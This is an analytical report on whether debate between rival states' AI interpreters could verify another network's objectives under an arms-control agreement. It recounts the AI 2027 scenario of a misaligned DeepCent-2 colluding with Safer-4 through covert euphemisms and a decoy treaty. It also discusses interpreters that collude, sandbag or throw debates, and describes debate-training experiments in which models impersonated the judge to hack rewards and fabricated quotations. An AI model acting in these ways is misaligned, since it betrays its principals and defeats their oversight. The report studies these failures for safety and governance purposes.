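# Partisan debaters, misaligned interpreters and collusion between rival states' AI systems

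## Two rival states, two AI interpreters and one network to judge

Arms control agreements depend on each party being able to verify whether the others are keeping to the terms. Inspectors can count and measure missiles and warheads, but an agreement about advanced artificial intelligence may have to cover what an AI system is trying to achieve. If a state declared that its most powerful system had only certain objectives, a rival would want to know whether that was true, and no human could tell by looking at the system. Under one proposal, each state would send its own AI system to examine the one in dispute, and the two would argue over the finding in front of a judge.

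The idea is adapted from oversight debate, in which one overseer trains two AIs to argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. When the two sides are rival states, each AI speaks for a government that may prefer a false verdict, and each AI may also have aims that its own government knows nothing about.

### Why nobody can read a network's objectives

A neural network consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input. The network takes in text as a list of numbers, multiplies and adds through many layers, and outputs a prediction. The intermediate results are called activations. A training procedure, not an engineer, sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them towards values that score better on some task. A language model is first trained to predict text, then rewarded for following instructions and keeping to a written specification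 of conduct.

No one ever types in a goal. If the finished network has one, it is somewhere in billions or trillions of unlabelled numbers. Mittelsteadt (2021) judged in *AI Verification*, an early study of how inspectors might police AI treaties, that even the most talented engineers cannot decipher the software machine learning produces. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) compare the available methods for studying such a network to psychology in *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a month-by-month story, since researchers watch how the system behaves, run experiments on it and piece together the clues.

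Good behaviour alone doesn't settle what motivates a network. One that has never lied to its developers may have a robust commitment to honesty. It may instead treat honesty as a means to some other end, and drop it when that end calls for something else. Or it may have learned to be honest only about the things its trainers can check. Kokotajlo and colleagues raise all of these possibilities. The fictional developers in their story cannot settle the question for one of their models, because its conduct is consistent with both the intended specification and a plan to bide its time.

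*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses a nuclear treaty to show why AI is harder to inspect. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, and trained experts from either side could validate the count against an objective standard. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to break a network down into components humans can understand, does not yet yield conclusive evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept.

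### What an interpreter does

From here on, an interpreter is an AI system that examines the inspected network for a state and reports on the network's objectives. That state is the interpreter's principal, the party it is supposed to serve. Most of an interpreter's likely tools already exist in some form, and Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a fair sample of them.

Some tools test the network's behaviour without examining its internals. One is the honeypot, a staged situation in which misbehaviour looks safe. For example, the network might be led to believe that the employee who monitors it has gone on sick leave and will never check its work again. The interpreter watches what the network does, wipes its memory, changes a detail and runs the scenario again. It can also ask the network to assess the same plan twice, described first as its own developer's and then as a competitor's, and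 see whether its assessment changes. The problem with all these tests is that a capable network may guess it is being tested.

Other tools read the activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on many examples of bad behaviour, such as plotting against humans, and then leave running on the network to flag similar patterns. An interpreter can also trace circuits, parts of the network that perform a recognisable task, such as retrieving a fact. To test whether these methods are reliable, researchers build "model organisms", networks they have deliberately misaligned, and check whether the tools detect the misalignment.

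A human team could do some of this, but an AI may be needed because the inspected network may be too large for people to trace and cleverer than they are. The judge then has to take a good deal on trust. If the interpreter produces a honeypot that the judge can rerun with the same bad result, it doesn't matter who found it. Such a honeypot is close to verifiable evidence, which an interpreter can withhold but cannot forge, because the judge can check it. But if the interpreter reports that some pattern deep in the activations looks like an intention to deceive, the judge mostly has to assess how trustworthy the interpreter is.

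### The example: State A, State B and a joint commission

State A owns the inspected network, and State B fears it. A has declared the network's objectives, and the two governments have set up a joint commission to judge. The commission hears both interpreters, then rules whether the network is compliant, meaning that it has the declared objectives, or non-compliant. Before either interpreter reports, the commission puts the probability of non-compliance at 20%. This figure is an assumption to make the arithmetic easy, not an estimate.

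A network could be non-compliant because State A built in an objective that it is hiding, or because training went wrong and A's declaration is mistaken but made in good faith. In the second case, A needs the truth as much as B does, though it may be slow to see this when the accusation comes from a rival.

Two reports with the same wording can deserve different weight, depending on how each interpreter came to make its report. If a hundred disputes of this kind involve twenty non-compliant networks, the commission should start each dispute with a 20% probability that the network is non-compliant. An interpreter that raises the alarm on sixteen of those twenty, and mistakenly on eight of the eighty compliant networks, is right in sixteen of its twenty-four alarms, so its alarm should raise that probability to about 67%. An interpreter that raises the alarm every time because its state wants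 a condemnation is right in twenty disputes out of a hundred, so its alarm should leave the probability at 20%.

B's interpreter can do little without access to the weights, but they are what A least wants B to have, since whoever holds them can run the system. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, treats this as a general tradeoff between transparency and security. The scheme it favours includes a data centre that both states have verified and that can run computations without exposing secrets. Unless otherwise stated, this report assumes that the commission has such a data centre and that both interpreters work there on the same copy of the network.

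### Four combinations of loyalty

An interpreter is loyal if it serves its principal. It is misaligned if it pursues aims that its own state did not give it and would reject. Two interpreters make four combinations possible, each prone to a different failure.

| State A's interpreter | State B's interpreter | The failure to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal | Loyal | Partisan argument, including false accusation |
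| Loyal | Misaligned | B is misled about a network it fears |
| Misaligned | Loyal | A vouches for a network that nobody has honestly checked for it |
| Misaligned | Misaligned | Collusion |

An interpreter that is loyal to its state may still mislead the judge. If A's government wants the network found compliant and B's wants it found non-compliant, each loyal interpreter will argue for its own government's verdict whatever the truth. Such an interpreter is a partisan debater. B has a particular temptation, because a condemnation could slow a competitor even if the network is harmless. Its interpreter may therefore make a false accusation, which is a report of non-compliance that the accuser disbelieves or knows it cannot support. It helps the commission that the two interpreters argue for opposite verdicts, because each then has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

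If only A's interpreter is loyal, that advantage weakens. B's interpreter might have some use for the inspected network and withhold what it finds. It would then tell B that there is nothing to worry about, and the commission would see two rivals agree. B's interpreter might also invent a violation if a quarrel between the states suits it. B would then sincerely believe the charge it brought, so the commission could not treat B's sincerity as evidence that the charge was true.

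If only B's interpreter is loyal, A is the state that is misled. A's interpreter reports no problems with the network, and A repeats this to the commission in good faith. When B correctly objects, A mistakes the objection for a manoeuvre.

When neither interpreter is loyal, neither faces an opponent who would expose it. The two can collude by agreeing on a verdict that serves them both at the expense of the states they represent. Agreement between the AIs of two hostile governments would normally be some of the most persuasive evidence a commission could hear, but here it may be worthless. The commission cannot tell which of the four combinations of loyal and disloyal interpreters it is dealing with.

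### An illustration: the summer of 2028 in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains the best-known picture of such a dispute. The forecast follows two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent, and has two endings. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) recounts the relevant one, the "slowdown", in which OpenBrain learns that its most capable model is misaligned and shuts it down. The company then spends a few months rebuilding with a design whose reasoning is easier to follow, which leads to a superhuman system, Safer-4, by the spring of 2028. DeepCent has not paused in the same way and hopes its existing tests would catch a misaligned model.

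In June 2028 the American and Chinese governments hold a summit. Some American delegates wear earpieces through which Safer-4 advises them, and the Chinese delegates have laptops connected to their new model, DeepCent-2. Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. The American diplomats pass this on and say they can prove it if China gives them access to the model's weights. The Chinese leadership declines because it suspects a ruse, and it has some reason to, since American attacks have been slowing Chinese AI progress for months.

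The Americans next offer a set of tests, designed by Safer-4, that China could run in its own data centres. China has older Chinese models build and run them, and the results indicate that DeepCent-2 is aligned. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, and they ask how long it has effectively been in charge of security at those data centres. The talks on this point make no progress.

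In the story, China corresponds to State A and the United States to State B. Unlike the running example, the story has no commission, and DeepCent-2 is both the inspected network and its government's trusted adviser. The same obstacles still apply. The accuser cannot show its proof without access that the accused has good reason to refuse. The accused can run the tests itself, but the suspect network may control the machines, so a clean result does not convince anyone who already suspects the network.

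In July DeepCent-2 approaches Safer-4 without its principals' knowledge. It admits to being completely misaligned, in a form that it can deny if China finds out. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest it might plant euphemisms in public writing that Safer-4 would understand and humans would not. This would be a covert channel, a means of passing information that observers do not recognise as communication. DeepCent-2 aims to accumulate power and computing resources and would readily betray the Chinese population. The two AIs divide the resources of space roughly according to each side's strength, with most going to Safer-4 and the Americans. DeepCent-2 would let the United States replace the Chinese government in exchange for a few extra per cent of those resources.

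They then write a public decoy treaty. Under it, both countries will replace their chips with new ones that can run only a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty. Consensus-1 will really enforce the secret bargain. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. Safer-4, which is loyal in this ending, reports the whole conversation to the White House, and both governments sign.

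This is not strictly collusion, because only one of the two states is betrayed by its AI. It belongs with the combination in which only B's interpreter is loyal, but the table does not show that B's government now knows the truth and profits from keeping quiet. B's government also could not easily have convinced China if it had wanted to. In the story, American officials might swear to the facts under a lie detector, but China would not trust a detector built by American AIs, and one built by Chinese AIs might be rigged to make the Americans look like liars.

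The scenario shows how China could act sensibly at nearly every step, given what it knows, and still sign an agreement that leads to its defeat. It is not evidence that such things will happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues call much of it guesswork and describe the part after 2026 as far less grounded than what comes before. They also chose to make DeepCent-2 misaligned, so the plot doesn't show how likely that is.

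### Where verification stands in late 2026

Published proposals for verifying AI agreements deal mostly with hardware and computation. Mittelsteadt asked whether a machine such as a drone contains any AI and which functions that AI could command. He proposed opening certain subsystems to inspectors, such as the one that fires the weapon, and leaving the rest closed. Inspectors would assume that any command from a closed subsystem might come from an AI. Because this method does not require inspectors to understand the AI, it cannot help settle a dispute about the AI's goals.

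Later work focused on data centres. Harack and colleagues base their approach on specialised chips because physical objects are easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms. They conclude that states could not verify rules about data-centre computations today but probably could after five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are also hopeful, and argue that physical inspection of data centres can often substitute for ideal technical tools that do not exist yet.

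The commission in the running example would need this kind of work, because it has to know that the network it inspected is the one State A runs. Harack and colleagues include methods for attesting a model's "fingerprint" among their possible mechanisms. However, identifying the network on the chips does not establish its goals. Harack and colleagues discuss evaluating models in an appendix, where they list sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test, among the open-ended challenges.

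Diplomacy has not produced inspections either. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to open a channel for AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) added that they would speed up work on military crisis communications. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the dialogue and the channel include no verification or enforcement, and that they are better understood as confidence-building measures, like the Cold War hotline, than as arms control. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship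 can bear.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that they pledged closer cooperation on AI but made no major breakthrough. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

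None of these arrangements gives either state a right to examine the other's models. The nearest thing is Bessent's expectation, stated in a speech on 10 November and reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), that the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Even with a generous exchange, each government would still test its own models on its own machines, as China did in the story when its older models cleared DeepCent-2.

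## What debate guarantees when one overseer trains both sides

The joint commission wants to let the two interpreters argue and trust that the true verdict will win. Researchers have proved roughly this for oversight debate, where a single overseer trains both AIs. The proofs depend on conditions that an AI company can arrange but two rival states mostly cannot.

### The rules of the game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game for an overseer that wants correct answers to questions too hard for its staff to check. Two AIs, conventionally named Alice and Bob, receive the same question. Each states an answer, and they may state the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks one winner. The overseer rewards the winner and penalizes the loser by the same amount, which makes the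 game zero-sum.

Training repeats the game over many questions. A single network usually plays both sides (self-play), so it always faces an opponent of its own strength. After training, the overseer can skip the debate and take the AI's answer, because the AI should have learned to give answers it could defend against a competent critic.

The scheme depends on Irving and colleagues' explicit assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If so, both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. These strategies would form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone. Experiments must test whether the assumption holds for a given subject.

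### Narrowing a long claim to one step

A variant of an example from Irving and colleagues shows why a lie might be hard to sustain. The question is how many prime numbers there are below 100. The judge can add, and can check whether one small number is prime, but will not do the whole count. The right answer is 25, but Alice says 26. Under the rules, she must split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob chooses which half to dispute.

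| Range in dispute | Alice's total | How she splits it | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–99 | 26 | 15 in 1–49, 11 in 50–99 | 50–99 |
| 50–99 | 11 | 6 in 50–74, 5 in 75–99 | 75–99 |
| 75–99 | 5 | 2 in 75–87, 3 in 88–99 | 88–99 |
| 88–99 | 3 | 1 in 88–93, 2 in 94–99 | 94–99 |
| 94–99 | 2 | 0 in 94–96, 2 in 97–99 | 97–99 |
| 97–99 | 2 | 1 in 97–98, 1 at 99 | 99 |

Alice now has to claim that 99 is prime. The judge divides it by three, and Bob wins. Alice could have hidden the error elsewhere, but her counts for the two halves must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong at every step. If she had said 25, the correct total, Bob would have had no wrong half to choose. The judge only has to check six additions and whether one number is prime. For the primes below a billion, about thirty splits would be enough.

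Computer scientists classify problems by the resources, such as time and memory, needed to solve them. A judge working alone can settle questions that are quick to solve. If an AI can supply a solution, the judge can also settle questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a debate of manageable length lets the same judge settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation took an extremely long time. One example is finding the best move in a version of Go with a limit on turns.

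The proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power and replaces the human judge with an algorithm. Irving and colleagues therefore present the result as an analogy and do not expect practical systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob won the argument about primes because he could count them himself and see which half was wrong, but debaters can't always find the error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that in debates between people, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called these obfuscated arguments.

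Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, an enormous product of two primes that is extremely hard to factor. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. The honest debater knows from a quick test that one of these claims is false, but saying which would be a step towards factoring the number. Splitting the ranges further does not help. The dishonest debater can likewise complain that a long, sound proof must contain a mistake somewhere. In either case, a judge who checks a single step will almost always find it correct.

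An argument about factors at least looks suspicious, but the physics arguments in the human debates did not. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for making more arguments like these. The debater picks a sub-claim that would support the wrong answer and has about an even chance of being true anyway, argues for it, and repeats. After enough rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false premises to prove almost anything. They concluded that a judge can essentially trust only conclusions whose whole argument the debaters have enough computing power to verify.

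This matters a great deal for the commission because State A's case for compliance amounts to a claim that no part of the network contains a hidden objective, much like the claim that no range contains a factor. State B's interpreter may have good reason, from the network's behaviour, to think that some part does contain one, yet be unable to find it. Whether or not the network has a hidden objective, A's interpreter will present the same list of supposedly clean parts, and B's can make the same complaint.

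### Letting the critic be unsure

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offered a guarantee for an honest debater with limited computing power, but the debaters had to write out the complete argument in steps a human could judge. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues kept the narrowing procedure but changed Bob's job.

Alice, now the prover, answers the question and breaks her answer into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each sub-claim but does not have to say which one is false. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that sub-claim down further. This continues until they reach a simple claim, which the human judge settles. In each round, if Alice called the direction of Bob's error correctly, she gains in proportion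 to its size and Bob loses the same amount. Before the last round, an error means that Bob's probability for a claim doesn't fit the probabilities he later gives its parts.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten sub-claims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one, which is probably true, so Bob is off by ten percentage points and she gains little. If she does the same at the next level, his error shrinks to about one point, so she no longer benefits from hiding a flaw from everyone, including herself.

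Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, if each round has few sub-claims, Bob needs not much more computation than Alice to produce estimates that she cannot, on average, tell from the truth. For an honest Alice to win, she must also be able to answer correctly every sub-claim that her argument raises, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. If two thirds of studies favour a drug, the argument that most do is fairly stable, because the majority survives even when a sixth of all the studies turn out to be flawed. A proof with a hundred steps is unstable if an error in any one of them would invalidate it.

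Alice loses if she has only unstable arguments, even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety. State A would disagree if its network was innocent and the commission couldn't clear it. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier version's definition of stability.

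*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into parts and states an answer for each. Bob can then either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses at once, or draw one part at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure, and continue the debate there.

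In their example, Alice claims that a majority of the papers in a field, two thirds of them, support some assumption. If there is no majority, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counted as favourable. Bob draws one of those at random, so he has at least a one in four chance of catching a lie. If she claims instead that 50 of 99 papers are favourable, a single mistake would overturn the majority, so Bob objects and wins.

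These odds multiply with each level of breakdown. If the chance is one in four at each of three levels, a single run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, and about 190 runs raise that chance to 95%. With 99 papers at each level, checking every branch would take 970,299 checks. Unlike its predecessor, the protocol works for every individual question, and honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol limited to asking human judges questions and using their answers can do substantially better on these problems.

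The protocol therefore still cannot handle long arguments in which every part must hold, such as the argument that no part of this network hides an objective. State A would do better to base its case on many overlapping tests, so that a hidden objective would have to spoil a large share of the results. The two states would have to agree beforehand what share of the tests must be passed for compliance, because the protocol needs a fixed rule for combining the parts.

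### What happened when researchers tried it

Language models do not play perfectly, and their judges make mistakes. The most relevant evidence on how well debate works under these conditions is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026), which used debate to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was the judge and stayed fixed throughout. In the baseline, the model, playing Alice, wrote a solution and the judge rewarded it if it seemed correct. In the debate version, the same network also played Bob, who criticised the solution before the judge voted. If Alice earned 0.75, Bob earned 0.25. The study used the true answers only to detect reward hacking, which means exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task, and not for training.

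Without a critic, Alice soon learned to fool the judge. About 30% of the way through training, around 90% of her solutions contained passages impersonating the judge or Bob, and her accuracy fell while her reward rose. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then held steady. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. The steadiness matters more than the higher peak, because an overseer without the true answers would not know when to stop training.

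The researchers had to restrain the critic to get this result. In early trials without word limits, Bob won almost every debate because his long arguments impressed the judge. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to end in a fooled judge unless designers restrict the debaters. With a weaker judge, Bob fabricated quotations and accused Alice of misreading the problem, but a round of rebuttal from Alice recovered much of the lost accuracy.

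They also gave the debaters bad instructions. Alice, told to answer wrongly, ended up about as accurate as usual, because solving the problem was the easier way to win. Bob, told to mislead a weakened judge, kept inventing errors. A Bob told to confirm correct solutions learned to nitpick just as much as one told to attack. The reward determined how the debaters behaved in these experiments, so it matters who sets the reward.

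*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a weaker judge, without any training. The study tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, either alone or against a critic that was free to agree. In three pairs the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what it said. When it didn't help, the judge had summarised the critic's objection as testimony instead of checking it. Rebuttals made no measurable difference. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat these conditions as a hypothesis, but a commission that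 cannot check what it hears has reason to worry that a critic would not help it.

Unlike those critics, the interpreters of two hostile states cannot choose their side, and the evidence on assigned sides is less favorable to debate. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of models argue opposite positions on whether an AI-written answer contained a mistake. They scored the verdicts out of 100, penalizing missed mistakes more than false alarms. Working alone, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.2 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.1. When the two debated with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the score fell to 24.9. In all six pairings, assigned-side debate did worse than the better model working alone, and the transcripts contained fabricated evidence and overconfident claims.

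Chen and colleagues explain this with the theory of cheap talk, the study of claims that carry no direct penalty, whether true or false. If each debater cares only about the verdict, there is always an equilibrium in which their statements are unrelated to the truth and a sensible judge ignores them both. Competition alone may therefore bring an improvement but doesn't guarantee one. The AI models were fairly weak by late 2026 standards, so the scores may not carry over to better ones. The theoretical point doesn't depend on the AI models, but it applies only to talk, not to evidence that the judge can check. The results of economic models of opposed advocates depend on that difference.

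Other work on panels of models has also been discouraging. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges and found that the best debating panel was right 87.0% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the best single judge. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) warns that extra rounds can entrench an early mistake.

Older studies of debate disagreed partly because their judges could see different things. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who could not read the passage in question, while a team led by Zachary Kenton found weaker and more mixed effects when the judge could see everything. The judge in the original 2018 experiment also had limited information. It was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters, one of them lying,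 chose them. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. The commission is in a similar position because it has the network but cannot read it. Debate could help it in the same way if the interpreters' evidence is as hard to fake as a pixel.

### What the guarantee needs, and what two states can supply

The theorems and the successful experiments rely, in varying degrees, on five premises:

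1. One designer sets the rewards of both debaters.
2. The rewards are exactly opposed.
3. The judge does not care which answer is true.
4. Both debaters see the same evidence.
5. Each debater really wants to win.

The commission can set speaking times and page limits, but each government trains its own interpreter in private. The equilibrium results describe where training leads when lying keeps losing, and an interpreter trained elsewhere may never have been trained under that condition. Several technical remedies are also lost unless the states cooperate. In the proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob builds his strategy by repeatedly querying Alice. State B could do this only if State A granted access to its interpreter. To stop debaters from shifting their meaning, Barnes and Christiano proposed letting each one question a copy of the other saved before the later rounds. The commission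 might keep such copies in its verified data centre if both states agreed. Self-play would also no longer keep the two sides equally strong.

Exact opposition between the debaters holds only in part. Loyal interpreters of opposed governments do compete for a single verdict. But Irving and colleagues let debaters choose what to argue so that nobody had to lie, whereas here one interpreter is always defending a falsehood. The states also care about more than the verdict, since both would lose from a war, and misaligned interpreters may have interests in common. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but saw a danger that debaters who can win together can also tell matching lies.

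An indifferent judge is hard to find for a dispute between great powers, because the commissioners their governments appoint will care a good deal about the answer. Irving and colleagues worried that even ordinary judges may believe what they want to hear, and suggested a majority vote among several people. A vote helps little if the judges' errors follow their nationality. When a judge is biased, skilful debaters learn to appeal to the bias. Narrowing the dispute to something checkable offers some protection, because even a biased commissioner would struggle to vote for an obvious falsehood, such as that 99 is prime. Using a neutral third party as judge might restore the premise that the judge is indifferent.

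In the verified data centre, both interpreters work on the same copy of the network, so they have some of the same evidence. But State A still knows how it trained the network and on what data, and State B may have intelligence that it will not reveal. If only A's interpreter knows about a flaw, B's cannot point it out. Debate also depends on what the judge can see. Irving and colleagues observe that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. Similarly, the interpreters cannot usefully debate training records that only A holds unless the commission can authenticate them.

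Loyal interpreters still try to win, but a misaligned one may lose on purpose. B's interpreter could challenge only the sound parts of A's case, and the commission would take the failed challenges as evidence that A was complying. The experiment with badly instructed debaters gives little reassurance here, because the overseer's rewards trained away Alice's misbehaviour, and Kenton and colleagues themselves call the experiment a mild test.

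The protocol of October 2026 could partly solve this problem. Bob only has to calculate how sensitive the argument is and draw a sub-claim at random. The commission could do that itself instead of relying on B's interpreter, provided that it can check the simple claims at the bottom of the argument. It cannot take over Alice's part, because that requires knowing the answers. A's interpreter could still make the inspection fail by arguing a true case badly, and the commission would then refuse to clear a compliant network.

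## Partisan debaters: each interpreter argues for the verdict its state wants

Two interpreters loyal to their states will at least each try to win, one arguing for acquittal and the other for condemnation. Courts have relied on paid advocates for centuries, and economists have worked out in some detail when competition between advocates should bring out the truth. The outcome depends largely on whether the judge can check their claims and whether the two sides really want opposite verdicts.

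### Partisanship, error and disloyalty

If B's interpreter reports that a compliant network is non-compliant, it may simply have made a mistake, in which case it would withdraw the report if shown the error. It may be a partisan debater, which would have reported the same about any network State A owned, with the approval of B's government. Or it may be disloyal and have made the report for reasons that would appal B's government.

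The commission can't tell from one report whether an interpreter is honestly mistaken, partisan or disloyal, though a long record might help. Honest mistakes clear some guilty networks and condemn some innocent ones. A partisan's wrong reports tend to favour the verdict its state wants. A disloyal interpreter's wrong reports tend to favour its own aims, which may happen to match its state's wishes for years.

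A partisan can invent charges, but it often doesn't need to, because it can do a good deal of damage by choosing which facts to show.

### Evidence that a side can hide but not fake

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) asks when a decision-maker can rely on people who have a stake in the decision. It assumes that all evidence is verifiable, so the parties can withhold information but cannot lie.

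Sometimes a judge can learn the truth from a single interested party. Suppose the judge knows that A has a test score, but not what it is. A would show the best possible score, so if A stays silent, the judge can infer that the score is lower. But then A should also show the second-best score, to avoid being thought to have a worse one, and so on down the scale until only the worst score is not worth showing. This works only if the judge knows what A could have shown and which verdict A wants, and assumes the worst when A stays silent. Milgrom and Roberts found that when the judge is this shrewd and well informed, competition between interested parties may add nothing.

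Competition helps a less able judge. Imagine one that believes the evidence in front of it and never wonders what is missing. If it is heading for the wrong verdict, the side that would suffer has the means to change its mind and every reason to do so. The argument can only settle on a verdict that neither side is able and willing to upset. That will be the verdict a fully informed judge would give, provided that four things are true:

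1. Neither side can forge evidence.
2. The judge understands the evidence it sees.
3. For every wrong verdict, at least one side would prefer the right one.
4. That side holds the evidence that would change the judge's mind.

If the judge is naive or poorly informed and these conditions fail, Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition is not generally sufficient.

### Five tests on one network

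Suppose the interpreters have run five tests on a network, which failed two and passed three. A non-compliant network has a 50% chance of failing each test and a compliant network has a 10% chance, independently of the other results. The commission initially puts the probability of non-compliance at 20%, and condemns the network if that probability reaches 50%. All these figures are made up.

If both interpreters hold all five results, A's shows the passes and B's shows the failures.

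| What the commission sees | Probability of non-compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| Only A's three passes | 4% |
| Only B's two failures | 86% |
| All five results | 52% |

The commission narrowly condemns. Every result was useful to somebody who held it, so the commission didn't have to be clever or ask what anyone was hiding.

Now suppose that only A holds the fifth result. The four results that both sides hold are one failure and three passes, which put the probability at 18%. A pass on the fifth test would lower it to 11%, and a failure would raise it to 52%. A's interpreter will disclose a pass but withhold a failure, and B's interpreter can't disclose the result because it doesn't know it. A commission that ignores the silence stays at 18% and acquits. One that treats silence as guilt infers a failure, since A would have disclosed a pass, so it moves to 52% and condemns,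 as it would have on the full record.

This reasoning fails when A has a legitimate secret to protect. Suppose the fifth test used a military task, and its record would show B what the network can do against air defences. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance A must withhold the record whatever the result. A would then stay silent after every failure and 30% of passes, so its silence should raise the commission's estimate only from 18% to 27%. About 59% of such silences would hide a pass. If the commission condemns the network because A is silent, it will more often than not condemn one that the full record would have cleared. If it doesn't, A can hide every failure by claiming secrecy.

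The verified data centre might help by running the test itself and releasing only "pass" or "fail". It could also log every test that either interpreter runs there. Without a log, the commission may not know whether A has a fifth result, so it could infer even less from A's silence.

A partisan interpreter can also mislead the commission without hiding anything, by choosing which test to run. Suppose B's interpreter designs a test that every non-compliant network fails, along with a quarter of compliant ones. If twenty of a hundred disputed networks are non-compliant, forty will fail, and half of those will be compliant. Each network that fails therefore has exactly a 50% chance of being non-compliant, which is enough for the commission to condemn all forty. It does so even though it knows the test's error rates, why B chose the test, and that only about twenty networks are non-compliant.

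B's interpreter has no reason to run a sharper test, since that would mean fewer condemnations, but A's interpreter does. Those forty networks face condemnation anyway, so a further test that clears some of them can only help A.

### Who goes looking for the evidence

Someone has to look for the evidence, which the discussion so far has treated as already found. Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) explains why two partisans may search better than one neutral investigator. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) summarizes the argument. The decision-maker can't verify how hard an investigator worked or what it found, so it must base the reward on the decision. Evidence for one side moves the decision, but if an investigator finds evidence for both sides, the evidence cancels out and the investigator is no better off than if it had found nothing.

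Suppose a search for evidence on either side succeeds half the time, and a single investigator earns a bonus whenever the decision moves away from the status quo. If it searches one side, it has a 50% chance of the bonus. Searching both sides gives it the same chance, because it must then find evidence on exactly one side, so it gains nothing from the second search. A bonus for keeping the status quo would reward it for not searching at all. Suppose instead that each side has an advocate who earns a bonus only when the decision goes its way. An advocate has no chance of the bonus if it doesn't search and a one in four chance if it does, because its own search must succeed and its opponent's must fail.

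The commission isn't paying anyone, but the two governments care enough about the verdict to provide the motive. That motive may not stay steady. Beniers and colleagues point out that if one advocate finds evidence early, the other may see that its preferred decision is out of reach and give up. The decision-maker can prevent this by also paying for a draw, or by having the advocates search in turn, which is cheaper but either takes longer or yields less.

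Beniers and colleagues also note that when there are only two possible decisions, a decision-maker who leans towards the status quo should hear the case for change first. A commission that starts at 20% would therefore use B's interpreter first. If that interpreter produced no evidence, the commission could skip A's.

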